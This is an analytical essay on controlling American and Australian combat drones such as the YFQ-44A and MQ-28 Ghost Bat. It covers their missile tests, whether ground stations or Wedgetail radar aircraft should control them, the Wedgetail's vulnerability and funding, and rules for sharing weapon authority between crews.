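The YFQ-44A became the first American CCA to launch a missile when it fired an AIM-120 at a simulated target in July 2026. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) cites an Air Force spokesperson who said the missile was inert. The shot therefore tested the launch but not the missile's ability to destroy a target.

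Before the shot, according to the U.S. Air Force, the drone carried an inert missile so that engineers could collect data on its handling. The team later used a simulated environment to check that the drone carried out the operator's weapon commands precisely.

The Air Force says a human always decides whether its CCAs release a weapon, but in the same announcement General Dale White says the drones can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

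Both statements can be true if a person decides whether to attack a particular target and the software carries out the attack. That matches the account Anduril's Mark Shushnar gave in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). The drone's software received a target track, an operator ordered an attack on that target, and the drone fired "as instructed". Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* likewise describes the drone running the firing sequence after a human authorised it.

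An operator might order the drone to attack one track within the next minute, provided the target stays south of a certain line. The software then flies the drone to a firing position, passes the target's position to the missile and chooses the moment of release. If the target crosses the line after 40 seconds, the drone holds fire. The software can decide whether and when to shoot, but it can't pick another target.

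The two statements would conflict if the "parameters" described a type of target and left the drone to choose which aircraft to attack. Shushnar's account makes that unlikely for the July test, but it doesn't commit the Air Force to the same arrangement in a war.

White's word "pilot" is also a little misleading. The Air Force did not say where the operator was, but New Atlas reports that the operator was on the ground. Shushnar described the attack as "beyond-line-of-sight", which fits a distant controller. If New Atlas is right, the test is evidence for control from ground stations rather than by fighter pilots. The three F-22 flights involved only simulated attacks.

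The other American CCA, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, has since fired an AIM-120 too. Greenbaum (2026) reports in *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* that the Air Force announced the shot on 30 November. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the target was again digital, but the missile came from an internal weapons bay.

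### A desk far from the fight

A ground station is probably the easiest place for an operator to work. It doesn't shake or run out of fuel, and a rested colleague can take over after a few hours while the drone stays on patrol. An intelligence analyst or a lawyer can stand beside the operator. Boeing used a ground station for the Ghost Bat's bomb release in California.

A company demonstration suggests that a distant operator may need to send only a few commands. In General Atomics' *Latest GA Autonomous Jet Demo Features Live Air-to-Air Engagement Capability*, an operator directed one real MQ-20 and three virtual drones to investigate several targets. After identifying the targets as threats, the operator ordered a beyond-line-of-sight attack. The drones moved into position, simulated missile launches, assessed the damage and returned to their patrol without further orders.

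Three of the four drones were virtual and General Atomics was describing its own product, so this is weak evidence that one person could manage four in combat. It does suggest that satellite delay is a minor problem for a ground station, because an operator who sends one command per attack can usually wait half a second for confirmation.

Dependence on the satellite is a much more serious problem. A ground operator may receive the air picture and send orders over the same link, so jamming could cut off both at once. If a Wedgetail loses its link to a drone, its crew can still use the aircraft's own radar to see where the drone is going, warn friendly fighters by radio and perhaps send one to deal with the target.

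An enemy can also attack a ground station, which can't move to avoid a missile. But Australia has room to put one far from danger. Adelaide, for example, is about 2,600 kilometres from Darwin. The RAAF could also build a second station and keep it updated with each drone's task, fuel state and encryption keys, so that losing one station wouldn't leave the drones without a controller.

### The Wedgetail as a target

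The Wedgetail combines some of the strengths of the other two. Its operators don't have to fly, its ten consoles let them share work, and it can often reach the drone directly. But it is a converted airliner with no missiles. Whenever its radar transmits, an enemy with suitable receivers can work out roughly where it is. The crew can switch the radar off to hide, but then they lose much of the information that makes the aircraft useful.

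China and Russia have both developed missiles that could threaten such an aircraft from far away. Outside estimates commonly put the range of China's PL-17 at around 400 kilometres and that of Russia's R-37M at around 300. These are best-case figures, because a target that turns away makes the missile fly farther, and the attacker needs an accurate position to aim at. But staying behind the front line doesn't by itself make a radar aircraft safe. Ukraine said it shot down two Russian A-50 radar aircraft in early 2024.

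How long a Wedgetail's crew has to react depends on how far away they detect the attacker. If an enemy jet carrying a missile with a 300-kilometre range approaches at 265 metres a second and they detect it at 500 kilometres, they have more than 12 minutes before the jet can fire. If the jet is stealthy and they detect it at only 320 kilometres, they have 75 seconds.

General Kenneth Wilsbach, then the American air commander in the Pacific, complained in 2022 that the older E-3 couldn't detect China's stealthy J-20 from far enough away, according to Dnes.bg's *Защо САЩ жертват ключови способности на самолетоносачите си?*. He wanted the E-7 for that reason. The E-7's radar should detect the J-20 from farther away, but nobody has published how much farther.

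The RAAF's plan to have Ghost Bats protect the Wedgetail would take a lot of drones. To stop a jet from firing at the Wedgetail from 300 kilometres away, a drone whose missile reaches 50 kilometres has to be at least 250 kilometres in front of the Wedgetail. If an attack could come from anywhere in a 90-degree sector, the drones must guard an arc nearly 400 kilometres long. If each drone covers 50 kilometres to either side, four must be in the air at once.

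Keeping four Ghost Bats on patrol would require others on the ground, being refuelled or repaired. Australia expects to have only nine or ten operational by 2028, so escorting one Wedgetail might take up most of the fleet. The drones could guard a narrower sector, which would leave gaps, or work with fighters, which would tie up the crewed jets they were supposed to free.

The escorts also depend on the aircraft they protect. If the Wedgetail retreats from a threat, its drones may have to fall back with it or operate with a weaker link. If an enemy destroys it, they lose their controller and its radar picture at the same time. Another crew or a ground station would have to be prepared before the attack to take over, because nobody aboard the Wedgetail could hand over the drones.

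### Six aircraft

Australia has only six Wedgetails, so losing even one would make continuous patrols harder to sustain. Suppose each aircraft spends 8 hours of a 12-hour flight on patrol and needs 12 hours on the ground between flights. Three aircraft can then keep one on patrol around the clock. If two of the six are in maintenance, the squadron has one spare. If another is overseas, as one was in the Gulf in 2026, the squadron has no spare, and the next breakdown interrupts the patrol.

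A Ghost Bat that could be controlled only from a Wedgetail would have no controller for part of the day. The RAAF has sixteen times as many F-35As and Super Hornets combined as Wedgetails. With so few Wedgetails, it would make little sense to design the drone around them without also letting someone else control it.

An escort in the air can't protect a Wedgetail on the ground, either. Dnes.bg, citing Military Watch Magazine, reported that an Iranian attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia destroyed an American E-3 in March 2026. To avoid a similar loss, the RAAF would need to spread its Wedgetails between bases or defend those bases better.

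### The American change of mind

The United States has spent two years arguing over whether the E-7 could survive a modern war. The Pentagon tried to cancel its own order in June 2025, citing cost overruns and concerns about survivability, according to SlashGear's *The Effort To Replace The US Military's Radar Planes*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted satellites to eventually take over most of the E-7's work, with the Navy's smaller E-2D radar aircraft filling the gap until then.

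Sixteen former four-star generals were among those who signed a letter objecting that the satellites weren't ready and the E-2D was less capable. Congress then provided $1.1 billion for the E-7 and barred the Pentagon from ending the programme (FlightGlobal, *US E-7 Wedgetail prototypes advance despite Pentagon opposition*, 2026). By then, seven NATO countries had dropped a joint plan to buy the aircraft, citing Washington's apparent lack of confidence in it.

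In February 2026 the Air Force promised to finish two prototypes but not to go further. It has since planned five more development aircraft and given Boeing a contract extension worth more than $2.3 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Five E-7 Wedgetails Under Contract In EMD Phase*. In May, Hegseth told Congress that he had asked for E-7 money in the 2027 budget after all (Camargos Pereira, 2026, *Pentagon confirms it will continue with the acquisition of E-7 Wedgetails*).

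The Pentagon wanted to take part of the E-7's funding from the Navy's aircraft budget, according to Aviation Week's *Pentagon To Raid Navy Aircraft Procurement To Fund Boeing E-7*. *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in June the House backed the $1.55 billion but spared the Navy's radar aircraft. *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail* (Novelly, 2026) adds that a transfer from classified Air Force funds went through. Dnes.bg puts the Navy's planned share at 42 per cent, or about $650 million. It is unclear what would replace that money.

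In August, the US Air Force began looking for companies to build E-7 training devices, according to *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers* (Singsit, 2026). That suggests it expects to operate the aircraft, although neither market research nor a set of development aircraft commits it to doing so.

The Pentagon may have reversed its decision only because its old E-3s are wearing out and nothing else is ready, so the reversal doesn't prove that the E-7 can survive near China. The reversal is still good for Australia, because a larger worldwide fleet should lower the price of spare parts and upgrades, possibly including software for controlling drones.

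### Splitting control between two aircraft

The RAAF could divide the job. A Super Hornet crew might direct a Ghost Bat's movements over a short-range link, while a Wedgetail crew, with more time and a wider view, keeps authority over the drone's weapons.

The December 2025 shot came close to this split. Aviation News' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Marks Breakthrough With First Autonomous Air-to-Air Engagement* (2025) called the drone's mission "fully autonomous", but the Super Hornet's crew tracked the target and permission to fire came from the Wedgetail. But Boeing said the Wedgetail's operator had custodianship of the drone, and didn't say that the fighter crew could move it. The full split apparently has not been tested, at least in public.

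Two crews who share a drone can give it conflicting orders. The Wedgetail might permit it to fire at a bomber just before the Super Hornet's crew tells it to turn away from an incoming missile. The turn would spoil the shot. Planners must decide beforehand which order the drone follows, and the turn is probably the better choice because a destroyed drone can't shoot. The permission to fire should lapse once the drone turns. Otherwise the drone might finish its turn and fire at a bomber that has meanwhile flown in front of a friendly tanker.

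Stopping a shot should be easier than permitting one. If the fighter crew sees that a suspected bomber is an airliner, they should be able to make the drone hold fire without first contacting the Wedgetail. A sensible rule would let either crew stop an attack but only the Wedgetail authorise one. Mistaken warnings would prevent some good shots, but that seems acceptable.

Both crews must also be referring to the same target. Otherwise, the fighter crew could position the drone against one track while the Wedgetail crew approves an attack on another a few kilometres away. The drone's software could compare the two track numbers and block the shot if they differ. One crew must also be responsible for monitoring the drone's fuel and keeping it clear of other aircraft, or each may assume the other is doing it.

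Splitting control makes the drone depend on two links. If each works 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both are available about 90 per cent of the time. A jammer close to the drone could block both at once.

The hardest thing to agree on is who should control the drones' weapons if the Wedgetail goes silent. Authority could pass automatically to the Super Hornet's crew, so the drones could keep fighting. But if the Wedgetail had only lost its link to the drones, its crew might believe they still controlled the weapons and send another fighter through an area where the Super Hornet's crew was approving a shot. If authority never passed automatically, the drones would be unable to fire after an attack had silenced the Wedgetail, when they would be needed most.

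A planned handover avoids most of these problems. If the Wedgetail has to retreat, its crew can give the fighter crew authority over named drones, in a set area and for a set time, while the crews can still talk to each other. For a sudden loss, commanders could limit the fighter crew to approving shots at aircraft attacking them or the Wedgetail. The drones would need that rule in their software before take-off, and the fighter crew would need to practise it beforehand because they would be taking over the weapons in the middle of a fight.
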